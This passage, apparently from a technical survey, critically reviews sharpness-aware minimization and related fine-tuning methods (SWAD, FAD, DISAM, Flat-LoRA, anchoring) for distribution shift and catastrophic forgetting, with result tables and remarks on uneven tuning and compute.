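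The CKA scores raise a similar question. TRAM-θₜ₋₁ and TRAM-x kept features closer to the pre-trained ones than any existing method did, scoring 0.57 and 0.54. TRAM-θ₀, the only variant whose formula refers to the pre-trained model, scored 0.45, about the same as Adam. That is consistent with TRAM using the divergence only to set a radius, not as a penalty. But there is no obvious reason why comparing with the previous step, or with noisy inputs, should preserve features so much better.

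### Adding a penalty to ASAM directly

A simpler way to combine the families is to add a trust-region penalty to the loss and minimise the total with ASAM. Sherborne and colleagues tried this with three penalties. They report that the combinations do worse than Adam alone, even after extensive tuning, but their tables support this for only one of the three tests. They conjecture that the penalty interferes with ASAM's neighbourhood.

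| Method | Wikipedia, unseen subjects (perplexity) | Papers, unseen subjects (perplexity) | XNLI, unseen languages (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.5 | 27.4 | 72.9% |
| ASAM | 25.9 | 26.8 | 74.0% |
| ASAM + TRPO | 27.0 | 30.2 | 74.1% |
| ASAM + R3F | 26.3 | 29.9 | 73.8% |
| ASAM + MESA | 26.6 | 29.7 | 73.2% |

On research papers, all three combinations were clearly worse than Adam, while on Wikipedia two were slightly worse and one was slightly better. On XNLI, all three beat Adam, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. ASAM with the TRPO penalty also scored slightly higher than ASAM alone on XNLI, but the other two combinations scored below both of their components.

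One possible reason for the poor results on research papers is that the penalty enters the second pass, where the weights include ASAM's nudge, so the divergence measures the nudge as well as the last update. In the normal-distribution example, an update of 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.00005 nats. Adding a nudge of 0.1 in the same direction raises the divergence to 0.006 nats, about 120 times larger. A penalty that barely affects ordinary training could therefore limit what the model learns under ASAM. The combinations did learn less from the fine-tuning data, reaching a perplexity of 13.4 to 13.7 on mathematics, compared with 10.3 for ASAM alone. The same combinations did no such harm on XNLI, which remains unexplained.

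## Results on images from unfamiliar domains

Sherborne and colleagues studied distribution shift in text. Others have tested SAM and related methods on images, in a field called domain generalisation. A domain here is a set of images with a common style or source, such as photographs or sketches. Researchers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model on several domains and measure its accuracy on a domain left out of fine-tuning.

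### The leave-one-domain-out test

Many of these experiments use the DomainBed benchmark. Its PACS dataset contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers fine-tune on three of these domains and test on the fourth, repeat this for each domain, and average the four accuracies. DomainBed also includes VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, and OfficeHome, which covers 65 kinds of everyday object. TerraIncognita consists of wildlife photographs from cameras in four places, and DomainNet has 586,575 images in six styles. The starting model is usually ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet.

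This test is more about how well a newly learned task carries over to a new style than about forgetting. *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, which can classify images without fine-tuning. On TerraIncognita, CLIP scored 33.4% before fine-tuning and 60.9% on held-out places after ordinary fine-tuning. On PACS, it scored 96.2% before and 96.1% after. CLIP's pre-training images probably included many sketches and cartoons, so these domains are hardly new to it.

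### How tuning can decide the winner

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the radius ρ and when to stop. DomainBed's usual rule is to set aside 20% of the images from the training domains and keep the settings that do best on them. Choosing settings by their accuracy on the held-out domain instead uses test labels that should stay hidden, and it favours methods with more settings to try. If all the settings are equally good but each measured accuracy is off by about one point at random, the best of five will look about 1.2 points better than it is, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points better.

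The number of settings tried can affect which optimiser scores best, even when the rule for choosing among them is sound. In *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried 20 combinations of settings per optimiser. SGD scored 79.9% on PACS and Adam 84.2%. They note that an earlier study with hundreds of trials per optimiser found SGD ahead of Adam, and they suggest that SGD needs more careful tuning.

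Accuracy on validation images from the training domains is an imperfect guide to accuracy on unfamiliar domains. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) found in *SWAD* that ordinary fine-tuning on PACS reached its best validation accuracy within six epochs and then fluctuated, so the result depended heavily on which checkpoint they kept. In their tests, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised in-domain accuracy from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered accuracy on the held-out domains from 85.3% to 83.8%.

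Results for the same method can differ between papers by more than the gains those papers report. Ordinary fine-tuning of ResNet-50 with Adam on TerraIncognita scored 46.1% in the original DomainBed results, 47.8% in Cha and colleagues' paper and 44.4% in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' paper.

### SAM against weight averaging

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) saves the weights at intervals late in training and uses their average as the final model. Cha and colleagues modified SWA to create SWAD, which averages the weights from every step within a period chosen using the validation loss. Averaging starts when this loss first stops falling and ends when it has stayed 20% or 30% above its level when averaging began.

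The table shows accuracy on held-out domains. All the rows use ResNet-50.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, published | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, re-run | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| SAM | 85.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 64.5% |
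| SWA | 86.9% | 76.6% | 69.3% | 49.2% | 45.9% | 65.6% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| SAM with SWAD | 87.1% | 78.5% | 69.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 65.5% |

Cha and colleagues report that SAM gains 1.2 points over the published baseline, but it gains only 0.3 points over their own re-run of that baseline. Most of the difference comes from DomainNet, where they trained for 15,000 steps instead of the 5,000 used for the published figure. The longer training alone raised ordinary fine-tuning by 3.1 points there. SWAD keeps most of its gain, which falls from 3.6 points to 2.7 against the re-run.

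SWAD beat SAM with about half the computation, because SAM needs two gradients per step and SWAD needs no extra ones. Cha and colleagues tuned the two methods roughly equally, running a DomainBed search for SAM and choosing SWAD's three settings on validation data. They had an interest in SWAD doing well, but plain SWA also beat SAM, by 1.1 points. SWA's lead over SAM depends on TerraIncognita, however. On the other four datasets, SAM averages 69.8%, SWA 69.7%, SWAD 71.1% and the re-run baseline 68.3%.

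SWAD combined with SAM performed worse than SWAD alone. Cha and colleagues conjecture that SAM makes the weights vary less during training, so averaging them has less effect.

Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, which compared SWA, SAM and averaged SAM weights on 42 tasks. Averaged SAM beat the weaker of the other two methods on 39 tasks and was often better than both. They left out domain generalisation because Cha and colleagues had already covered it, so their results concern in-distribution accuracy. These range from a loss of about half a point to a gain of 2.6 points.

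Kaddour and colleagues' results also suggest that SWAD may not work as well on every kind of network. On CIFAR-100, SWA raised the accuracy of a WideResNet by 1.6 points but lowered that of ViT-B/16, a transformer, by 0.1. SAM raised their accuracy by 1.8 and 0.2 points respectively, but again used twice the computation per step. The table above only has results for ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network like WideResNet. Kaddour and colleagues tuned SAM's radius over five values and SWA's starting point over four, but they took most of the shared settings, such as the learning rate, from earlier work, which they acknowledge may have put the flat-minimum methods at a disadvantage.

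### FAD: penalising steep slopes nearby

Zhang, Xu and colleagues designed a sharpness-aware method specifically for domain generalisation. Besides sharpness, their method, Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization (FAD), penalises the steepest slope within the radius. Each update takes four gradients:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient, g₀.
2. Move a distance ρ along g₀ and compute g₁, as SAM does. The difference h₀ = g₁ − g₀ shows where the slope is increasing fastest.
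3. Return to the current weights, move a distance ρ along h₀ and compute g₂.
4. From there, move a further ρ along g₂ and compute g₃. Let h₁ = g₃ − g₂.
5. Update the weights with g₀ + β(αh₀ + (1 − α)h₁).

If α and β are both 1, the update uses g₁, the SAM gradient. In the two-weight example from the section on SAM, with ρ = 0.05, h₀ is (0.354, 0.035) and h₁ is (0.415, 0.028). With α = 0.5 and β = 1, FAD would use the gradient (1.384, 1.032), which points slightly more towards the high-curvature direction than SAM's gradient of (1.354, 1.035).

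Across six datasets (the five in DomainBed plus NICO++), FAD averaged 67.6% accuracy, SAM 66.4% and Adam 65.6%. AdaHessian and AdaBelief, which do not target flatness, averaged 66.3% and 66.2%, close to SAM.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also reported training times, which few papers on these methods do. The averages below cover PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and NICO++.

| Optimiser | Steps | Training time (seconds) | Average accuracy |
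|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,000 | 1,614 | 76.3% |
| Adam | 10,000 | 3,050 | 76.2% |
| SAM | 5,000 | 3,326 | 77.1% |
| Adam | 15,000 | 4,479 | 77.3% |
| FAD | 5,000 | 5,058 | 78.7% |
| SAM | 10,000 | 6,507 | 77.6% |
| SAM | 15,000 | 9,960 | 78.0% |

With about the same training time, SAM beat Adam by 0.9 points (77.1% against 76.2%). But Adam's accuracy did not rise steadily with more training, and 15,000 steps of Adam took a third longer than 5,000 steps of SAM and gave higher accuracy. FAD had a clearer lead, beating Adam by 1.4 points in a similar time and beating SAM even when SAM trained for twice as long.

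FAD compares less favourably with weight averaging. On the five DomainBed datasets, FAD alone averages 65.3%, the same as Zhang, Xu and colleagues got from Adam with SWAD, which needs only one gradient per step. Adding SWAD to FAD raised the average to 66.5%, so FAD may improve on SWAD within one set-up. However, the best published result for SWAD is higher, at the 66.9% that Cha and colleagues reported with Adam.

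### DISAM: balancing the domains

The results for SAM on TerraIncognita conflict. SAM scored 4.5 points below ordinary fine-tuning in Cha and colleagues' experiments and 1.3 points above it in those of Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Zhang, Fan and colleagues found SAM worse on this dataset at every radius they tried. They argue that the domains the model has learned least well have the largest gradients and so dominate SAM's perturbation of the weights.

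Their remedy, Domain-Inspired SAM (DISAM), subtracts λ times the variance of the domains' losses from the loss that SAM uses to choose its nudge. This changes how much each domain's gradient counts. With M training domains, the weight on domain i becomes

αᵢ − (2λ/M) × (Lᵢ − average loss)

where αᵢ is the domain's share of the data and Lᵢ its loss. For example, take three equally large domains with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the default, their weights change from 0.333 each to 0.353, 0.333 and 0.313. The final gradient at the nudged point still comes from the ordinary loss.

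With ResNet-50, DISAM averaged 66.4% on DomainBed, against 64.5% for SAM. On TerraIncognita, DISAM scored 47.9% and SAM 43.3%. This 4.6-point gain is surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights, although the change would be larger early in training, when losses can differ more. All five SAM figures match those Cha and colleagues published three years earlier, so Zhang, Fan and colleagues probably did not re-run SAM for this table, and the comparison may combine separate sets of experiments. DISAM uses about as much computation as SAM, taking only about 0.01 seconds longer per step, but both compute twice as many gradients as ordinary fine-tuning.

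SAM's poor result on TerraIncognita may have little to do with unfamiliar domains. It also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on new images from the training domains, scoring 88.9% compared with 93.6%. This suggests that SAM had not learned the task as well in the time available.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues then applied both methods to CLIP using CoOp, which trains a short prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, and CLIPOOD, which fine-tunes the image encoder. The first column of results is the average over DomainBed. The second column gives results on OfficeHome and DomainNet, where they removed half of the classes from the fine-tuning data and tested the model on those classes in held-out domains.

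| Method | DomainBed | Classes absent from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 70.2% | 67.4% |
| CoOp | 73.4% | 66.3% |
| CoOp with SAM | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| CoOp with DISAM | 74.8% | 69.6% |
| CLIPOOD, re-run | 77.9% | 66.9% |
| CLIPOOD with SAM | 76.9% | 66.9% |
| CLIPOOD with DISAM | 78.8% | 69.7% |

On DomainBed, SAM helped CoOp but hurt CLIPOOD, mainly because its accuracy on DomainNet fell from 63.1% to 58.6%. DISAM beat the re-run of CLIPOOD by 0.9 points, but it beat CLIPOOD's published average of 78.6% by only 0.2 points.

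The second column comes closer to measuring forgetting, because CLIP could already recognise the missing classes. CoOp and CLIPOOD each made it slightly worse at recognising them. With DISAM, it ended more than two points better than before fine-tuning. SAM used as many gradients as DISAM but gained less with CoOp and nothing with CLIPOOD, so extra computation does not explain DISAM's result. This is some of the best evidence that a sharpness-aware method can protect a pre-trained model, though it comes from DISAM's developers and covers only two datasets.

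### Eight kinds of SAM

The largest gains claimed for SAM under distribution shift come from *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024), which reports that SAM beats Adam by 4.76% on average and that the strongest variants beat it by 8.01%. For shifted data, the paper also derives an error bound that includes sharpness.

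Besides SAM, ASAM and Fisher SAM, they tested five variants:

- K-SAM computes both gradients from only the examples with the highest loss, here half of each batch.
- LookSAM computes the SAM gradient once every five steps and reuses part of it in between.
- FriendlySAM removes an estimate of the full training set's gradient from the nudge, leaving the part specific to the current batch.
- NoSAM nudges only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.
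- ESAM nudges a random part of the weights and uses the examples whose loss the nudge raises most.

The models were tested on four datasets. In Rotated MNIST, the training images are upright handwritten digits and the test images are digits rotated by 60 degrees. In Color MNIST, the shift adds 1 to every pixel value, which moves the range from 0–1 to 1–2. Covertype is a table of measurements for predicting the type of forest at a location, and its test data come from places farther from water. Portraits consists of American school photographs from 1905 to 2013. The task is to predict the sitter's gender, with the oldest 2,000 photographs used for training and the newest 2,000 for testing.

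The networks were small, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers for images and three layers for the tabular data. Schapiro and Zhao mention no pre-training, so these experiments do not test fine-tuning.

The table gives accuracy on the shifted data, averaged over three runs, and the number of settings that they tried for each method.

| Method | Settings tried | Rotated MNIST | Color MNIST | Covertype | Portraits | Average |
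|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1 | 25.3% | 85.0% | 69.8% | 86.4% | 66.6% |
| SAM | 5 | 26.1% | 93.9% | 72.3% | 87.8% | 70.0% |
| ASAM | 5 | 26.1% | 93.7% | 72.7% | 87.2% | 69.9% |
| K-SAM | 5 | 26.0% | 95.4% | 70.1% | 87.7% | 69.8% |
| NoSAM | 5 | 24.8% | 95.3% | 72.5% | 87.7% | 70.1% |
| ESAM | 10 | 25.8% | 95.7% | 72.4% | 88.3% | 70.5% |
| LookSAM | 15 | 25.8% | 96.3% | 72.8% | 88.1% | 70.8% |
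| FriendlySAM | 15 | 26.8% | 95.6% | 73.6% | 90.8% | 71.7% |
| Fisher SAM | 20 | 27.2% | 96.5% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 71.4% |

The headline figures are relative gains, so a rise from 85.0% to 93.9% counts as 10.5%. In percentage points, SAM's average gain is 3.4, and the 8.01% figure becomes 5.4. No single method achieved that figure, because it uses the best variant for each dataset. FriendlySAM came closest, with 5.1 points. About two-thirds of SAM's total gain comes from Color MNIST, and its average gain on the other three datasets is 1.6 points.

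Schapiro and Zhao matched neither tuning nor computation across methods. They used one set of settings for Adam but reported the best accuracy over all the settings of each SAM variant, and they describe no validation set for choosing among them. Average accuracy closely tracks the number of settings tried. The four methods with five settings averaged between 69.8% and 70.1%, and the four with more averaged between 70.5% and 71.7%. On Covertype, the reported spread in Adam's accuracy is 2.3 points. If that is the standard deviation between runs and the SAM variants are similarly noisy, choosing the best of 20 equally good settings would add about 2.5 points by chance. Fisher SAM leads Adam by 3.3 points on this dataset.

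The learning rates also differed, at 0.01 for SAM and 0.001 for Adam. Both trained for the same number of epochs, so SAM computed twice as many gradients. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

Schapiro and Zhao attribute Fisher SAM's good results to the Fisher matrix being equal to the Hessian. But their version uses the same squared-gradient estimate as Kim and colleagues' code, so its perturbation can be almost the same as SAM's. The larger number of tries is a simpler explanation for the results.

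They then repeated the comparison with gradual domain adaptation, in which the model adapts to the new domain through a series of intermediate ones. For Rotated MNIST, the intermediate domains are digits rotated by angles between 0 and 60 degrees. These images have no labels, so the model labels each set and trains on those labels before moving to the next.

The gains were much smaller here. SAM's average accuracy was 0.7 percentage points higher than Adam's, a relative gain of 0.82%. The abstract gives a relative gain of 1.52% for the best variant on each dataset, but the accuracies in the table give 1.42%, or 1.2 points. Fisher SAM only tied with SAM, and K-SAM, LookSAM and ESAM had lower averages than Adam. The intermediate images made far more difference than the choice of optimiser, raising Adam's accuracy on Rotated MNIST from 25.3% to 93.8%.

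### Simpler ways to stay close to the pre-trained model

Several methods that need little or no extra computation also aim to preserve what a pre-trained model can do. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, training the last layer first raised OOD accuracy by almost ten points, far more than SAM did on DomainBed, though the datasets were different. WiSE-FT, an even simpler method, takes a weighted average of the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights after training.

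WiSE-FT needs a suitable output layer in the pre-trained model. In the toy model of fine-tuning, the head starts at v = 0 and ends at 0.79, while b₁ goes from 1 to 1.27. With the weights halfway between these values, the model outputs 0.45 on its training example instead of 1. The method makes more sense for CLIP, which can classify images before fine-tuning, or for a model that already has a head for the right labels.

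Hwang and colleagues compared these remedies on ImageNet-RIB, their benchmark of eight ImageNet variants. For three ViT-B/16 models, the table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the variants not used for fine-tuning. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images, and LAION-2B has two billion.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
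| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| Last layer only | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.9 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Average of four models | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |

LwF trains the model to reproduce the pre-trained model's outputs on the new images, so it is a trust-region penalty with the pre-trained model as reference. EWC instead penalises moving the weights away from their pre-trained values. The last row gives results for averaging the weights of the pre-trained model and the models from full fine-tuning, LwF and EWC, which requires three training runs.

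For the two ImageNet models, all of these anchoring methods did better than full fine-tuning, and most left the model more robust than before fine-tuning. For the LAION-2B model, they only reduced the loss of robustness, LwF by about 4 points and EWC by about 26. The gap between LwF and EWC fits the limitation described earlier, that a penalty on predictions preserves those predictions only on the fine-tuning inputs. But the two penalties may also have differed in strength, so the gap does not prove that anchoring weights is better in general. EWC did worse than full fine-tuning on a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, losing 8.9 points compared with 5.2.

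WiSE-FT was more dependable, beating full fine-tuning for all 15 models that started with an ImageNet head. When Hwang and colleagues used CLIP's own text-based classifier instead, WiSE-FT still helped the transformers, but three ResNet-50 models did slightly to moderately worse with it than with full fine-tuning.

The main comparison used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten epochs for all methods. This avoids favouring a method by tuning it more, but the baseline may be poor as a result. When Hwang and colleagues switched to AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points under full fine-tuning instead of 38.1. This change reduced the drop by more than EWC, WiSE-FT or averaging four models had under SGD, without computing extra gradients. The result does not show whether the optimiser or the smaller learning rate was responsible, or whether anchoring would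 have helped further.

Fine-tuning also affects which pre-trained model looks best. The LAION-2B model starts with an average OOD accuracy of 61.5%, and the ImageNet model with 42.7%. After full fine-tuning with SGD, the LAION-2B model falls to about 23% and the ImageNet model reaches 44%. The LAION-2B model would keep about 57% with the gentler AdamW settings, or about 59% if only its last layer were trained, though last-layer training usually gives lower accuracy on the fine-tuning task itself.

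## Results on large language models and low-rank adapters

Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021) ran the first substantial test of SAM on language models in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*. They fine-tuned T5, a model that treats every task as turning one text into another, in four sizes from 77 million to 3 billion weights. The tasks included GLUE, the harder SuperGLUE, and three sets of factual questions that the model must answer from memory. The table shows some of the scores. The TriviaQA columns give the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

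| T5 size | SuperGLUE | with SAM | SuperGLUE, 5% of the data | with SAM | TriviaQA | with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (77 million) | 67.7 | 68.4 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Base (250 million) | 75.3 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 56.7 | 15.3 | 17.4 |
| Large (800 million) | 84.3 | 84.6 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 20.9 | 24.2 |
| XL (3 billion) | 87.2 | 89.1 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 31.1 | 32.6 |

SAM raised the average score at every model size, and the gain showed no clear trend with size. The largest relative gains were on the factual questions. Cutting the training data to 5% increased the SuperGLUE gain at three of the four sizes, but it did not do the same for TriviaQA, where SAM lowered the XL model's score from 15.3 to 14.5.

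Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment once and kept the best checkpoint for each score, so small differences mean little. Some baselines also look weak. Without SAM, the Large model did worse than the Base model on two GLUE tasks, which accounts for part of SAM's 2.1-point GLUE gain at that size. Still, SAM beat ordinary fine-tuning on SuperGLUE at every radius Bahri and colleagues tried on T5 Base, from 0.02 to 0.4, whereas Mastromichalakis found that a radius of 0.05 harmed RoBERTa. All of these tests use data from the same source as the fine-tuning set.

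### Why SAM does poorly in language modelling

SAM has a worse record when a language model learns from scratch to predict the next token (a word or word fragment). Singh and colleagues traced the problem to the way SAM's nudge changes the gradient. For one example, the gradient is a product of two factors:

∇L = Jᵀ(p − y)

J is the Jacobian, which measures how much each logit changes with each weight. The vector p holds the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. SAM computes both J and p − y at the perturbed weights. To first order, its gradient therefore differs from the ordinary gradient by the sum of a term from the change in p − y (the logit path) and a term from the change in J (the functional path).

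Suppose a model has two weights, a = b = 1, and gives the correct label a score of ab, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.731. With ρ = 0.1, SAM's nudge lowers both weights to 0.929 and the probability to 0.703. The gradient for each weight then has these sizes:

| Factors taken from the nudged weights | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary training) | 0.269 |
| Both (SAM) | 0.276 |
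| p − y only | 0.297 |
| J only | 0.250 |

The two parts oppose each other here, and the logit part outweighs the other, so SAM raises the model's confidence slightly faster than ordinary training does. Singh and colleagues found that the two parts mostly opposed each other in real networks too. In image transformers, they were of similar size for most of training. In language models trained on C4, a large collection of web text, the logit part made up nearly all of SAM's extra gradient.

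A model can reduce the logit part of sharpness by becoming more confident, whether or not its predictions are correct. For two labels, that part contains the factor p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at a predicted probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99.

Functional SAM keeps only the functional path by taking J from the nudged weights and p − y from the original ones. It needs the same amount of compute as SAM. Singh and colleagues got their best results by also preconditioning the nudge. They divided each entry by AdamW's running record of the size of that weight's gradients, much as Fisher SAM does. The table gives the loss on held-out C4 text for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight.

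| Model size | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned functional SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | failed | failed | 2.61 |

At 1.2 billion weights, functional SAM lowers perplexity from 13.9 to 13.6. The two failed runs broke down numerically. Singh and colleagues compared the methods at an equal number of steps, so functional SAM used twice as many gradients as AdamW. With the same amount of computation, AdamW might have closed the gap.

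Plain SAM found flat weights. In the smallest model, the largest curvature was 2.7 with SAM, 6.2 with the best functional method and 10.6 with AdamW, but SAM had the highest loss of the three. These experiments did not test fine-tuning or unfamiliar text.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning all of a model's billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so many practitioners use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each pre-trained weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, A and B have 65,536 entries between them, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins exactly at the pre-trained model. After training, practitioners add BA to W, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

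The simplest way to combine SAM with LoRA is to perturb only the adapter matrices, A and B. Li, He and colleagues (2024) object in *Flat-LoRA* that this measures flatness in a very small part of the weight space. While B is small, perturbing the adapter changes the merged weights only in directions that A covers. Suppose an adapter can change a weight w₁ but not w₂. Two values of w₁ fit the data equally well and are equally flat along w₁, but the curvature along w₂ is 1 at the first value and 100 at the second. SAM on the adapter treats the two values alike, while perturbing all the merged weights favours the first.

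Fine-tuning never changes w₂, so the difference matters only if unfamiliar data shift the loss surface along directions the adapter cannot move the weights in. Keskar and colleagues' account of wide and narrow minima rests on the same untested assumption.

Flat-LoRA adds random noise to the merged weights at each step, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the adapter matrices A and B. The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of σ times the root-mean-square weight in its row, with σ = 0.05 (5%) for language models. This method lowers the average loss around the current weights rather than the worst loss, and it needs no second gradient. The program can regenerate the noise from a random seed instead of storing it.

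Li and colleagues compared the options on two GLUE tasks with T5 Base, using three runs each.

| Method | What it nudges | CoLA | MRPC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Nothing | 82.9% | 88.6% | 1× |
| LoRA with SAM | A and B | 83.3% | 89.0% | 2× |
| LoRA with SAM | Merged weights | 83.7% | 89.3% | 2× |
| LoRA with random noise | A and B | 83.2% | 88.8% | 1× |
| Flat-LoRA | Merged weights | 83.6% | 89.6% | 1× |

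Perturbing the merged weights did better in every case, though by margins close to the variation between runs. Random perturbations also matched SAM, whereas in the earlier image experiments they were clearly weaker than perturbations along the gradient.

The gains were larger on Llama 2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it solved 57.5% of GSM8K's school-level problems with LoRA, 60.7% with Flat-LoRA and 59.4% with full fine-tuning.

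Two further experiments used data unlike the fine-tuning set. In the first, Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-100-C, which contains the same kinds of image with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Flat-LoRA's lead over LoRA grew with the corruption, from about one point on clean images to 1.4 at the mildest level and 3.6 at the most severe. This experiment does test a new domain, and it is one of the clearer results in favour of flatness, although corrupted photographs are a narrower shift than a new language or subject.

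In the second, they fine-tuned Llama 2-13B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested it on four benchmarks.

| Method | MMLU (knowledge) | DROP (reading) | BBH (reasoning) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 52.4 | 38.2 | 35.4 | 15.4 |
| LoRA | 51.2 | 37.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 |
| Flat-LoRA | 51.9 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 15.2 |

Flat-LoRA closed most of the performance gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but did not outperform full fine-tuning. Without the model's scores before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether Flat-LoRA helped the model learn more or forget less.

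### SAM against forgetting

Much of the newer work on language models measures only what a model retains after fine-tuning, though the label "OOD" can obscure this. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), for instance, uses "OOD" for general abilities that a model acquired in pre-training and that fine-tuning did not target. A model can do well on such a test without handling anything new.

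Li and Fang (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, report a direct link between the flatness of the loss landscape and how much the model forgets. Tuning with SAM reduced forgetting on three datasets and at several model sizes, and combining SAM with existing methods against forgetting reduced it further.

There is a gap in the theory here, because SAM in fine-tuning flattens the fine-tuning loss, while forgetting is a rise in the loss on the original training data. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, address the second loss directly. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ from a point where the pre-training loss has almost no slope, that loss rises by about

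½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖² × κ

H is the Hessian of the pre-training loss, and κ is its curvature in the direction of Δ. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.1, this loss rises by 0.05 when κ is 10 and by 0.01 when κ is 2. Watts and colleagues therefore used SAM during pre-training on general text.

The experiments pre-trained small models on up to 192 billion tokens, fine-tuned each with a range of learning rates, and compared models that had learned the new data equally well. Fine-tuning a model with 60 million weights on code raised its pre-training loss by 0.5 if it had been pre-trained with AdamW and by 0.1 if it had been pre-trained with SAM. The benefit of SAM was smallest for Tülu-3, an instruction dataset that is probably closer to the pre-training text.

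SAM used twice the computation in these comparisons, but more AdamW training might not have helped, because the AdamW models became more fragile the longer they trained. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pre-training loss, so slower learning does not explain the result.

The AdamW baseline was at a disadvantage because Watts and colleagues chose its learning rate to minimise the pre-training loss. They then found that higher learning rates reduced forgetting, as did decaying the rate over a shorter period at the end of training. AdamW may therefore provide some of SAM's benefit without extra computation.

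Their largest experiment started from OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued training on 50 billion more with either AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned both versions. The SAM version started slightly behind on a suite of general benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2), but its score fell 31% less after fine-tuning on one mathematics set, 22% less on another and 35% less on Tülu-3. SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile, a music dataset.

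The curvature measurements partly support the explanation. In the 60-million-weight models, SAM lowered κ in the direction that fine-tuning took. However, the formula usually overestimated the rise in loss and became less accurate with longer pre-training, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. These results all concern retention, and Watts and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models did better on new subjects within the fine-tuning task.

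### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked whether forgetting correlates with changes in a model's predictions, weights or internal features. They taught the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct three new skills (mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools) and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks before and after training.

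One group of models was trained by supervised fine-tuning on written answers, and another by reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several answers from the model, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning retained much more of their earlier abilities.

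KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), averaged over inputs from the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across both groups. In a small network that learned to label digits as odd or even, it accounted for 96%, more than other measures did.

| Measure of change | Share of the variation in forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) | 96% |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) | 93% |
| Change in weights, scaled by the Fisher matrix | 58% |
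| Change in internal features | 52–55% |
| Sum of the absolute changes in weights | 34% |

KL's good performance is surprising, because the divergence on the new task's inputs does not directly measure how predictions change on other inputs. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why the link holds.

The digit experiment did go beyond correlation. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so many sets of training labels give perfect accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on the labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

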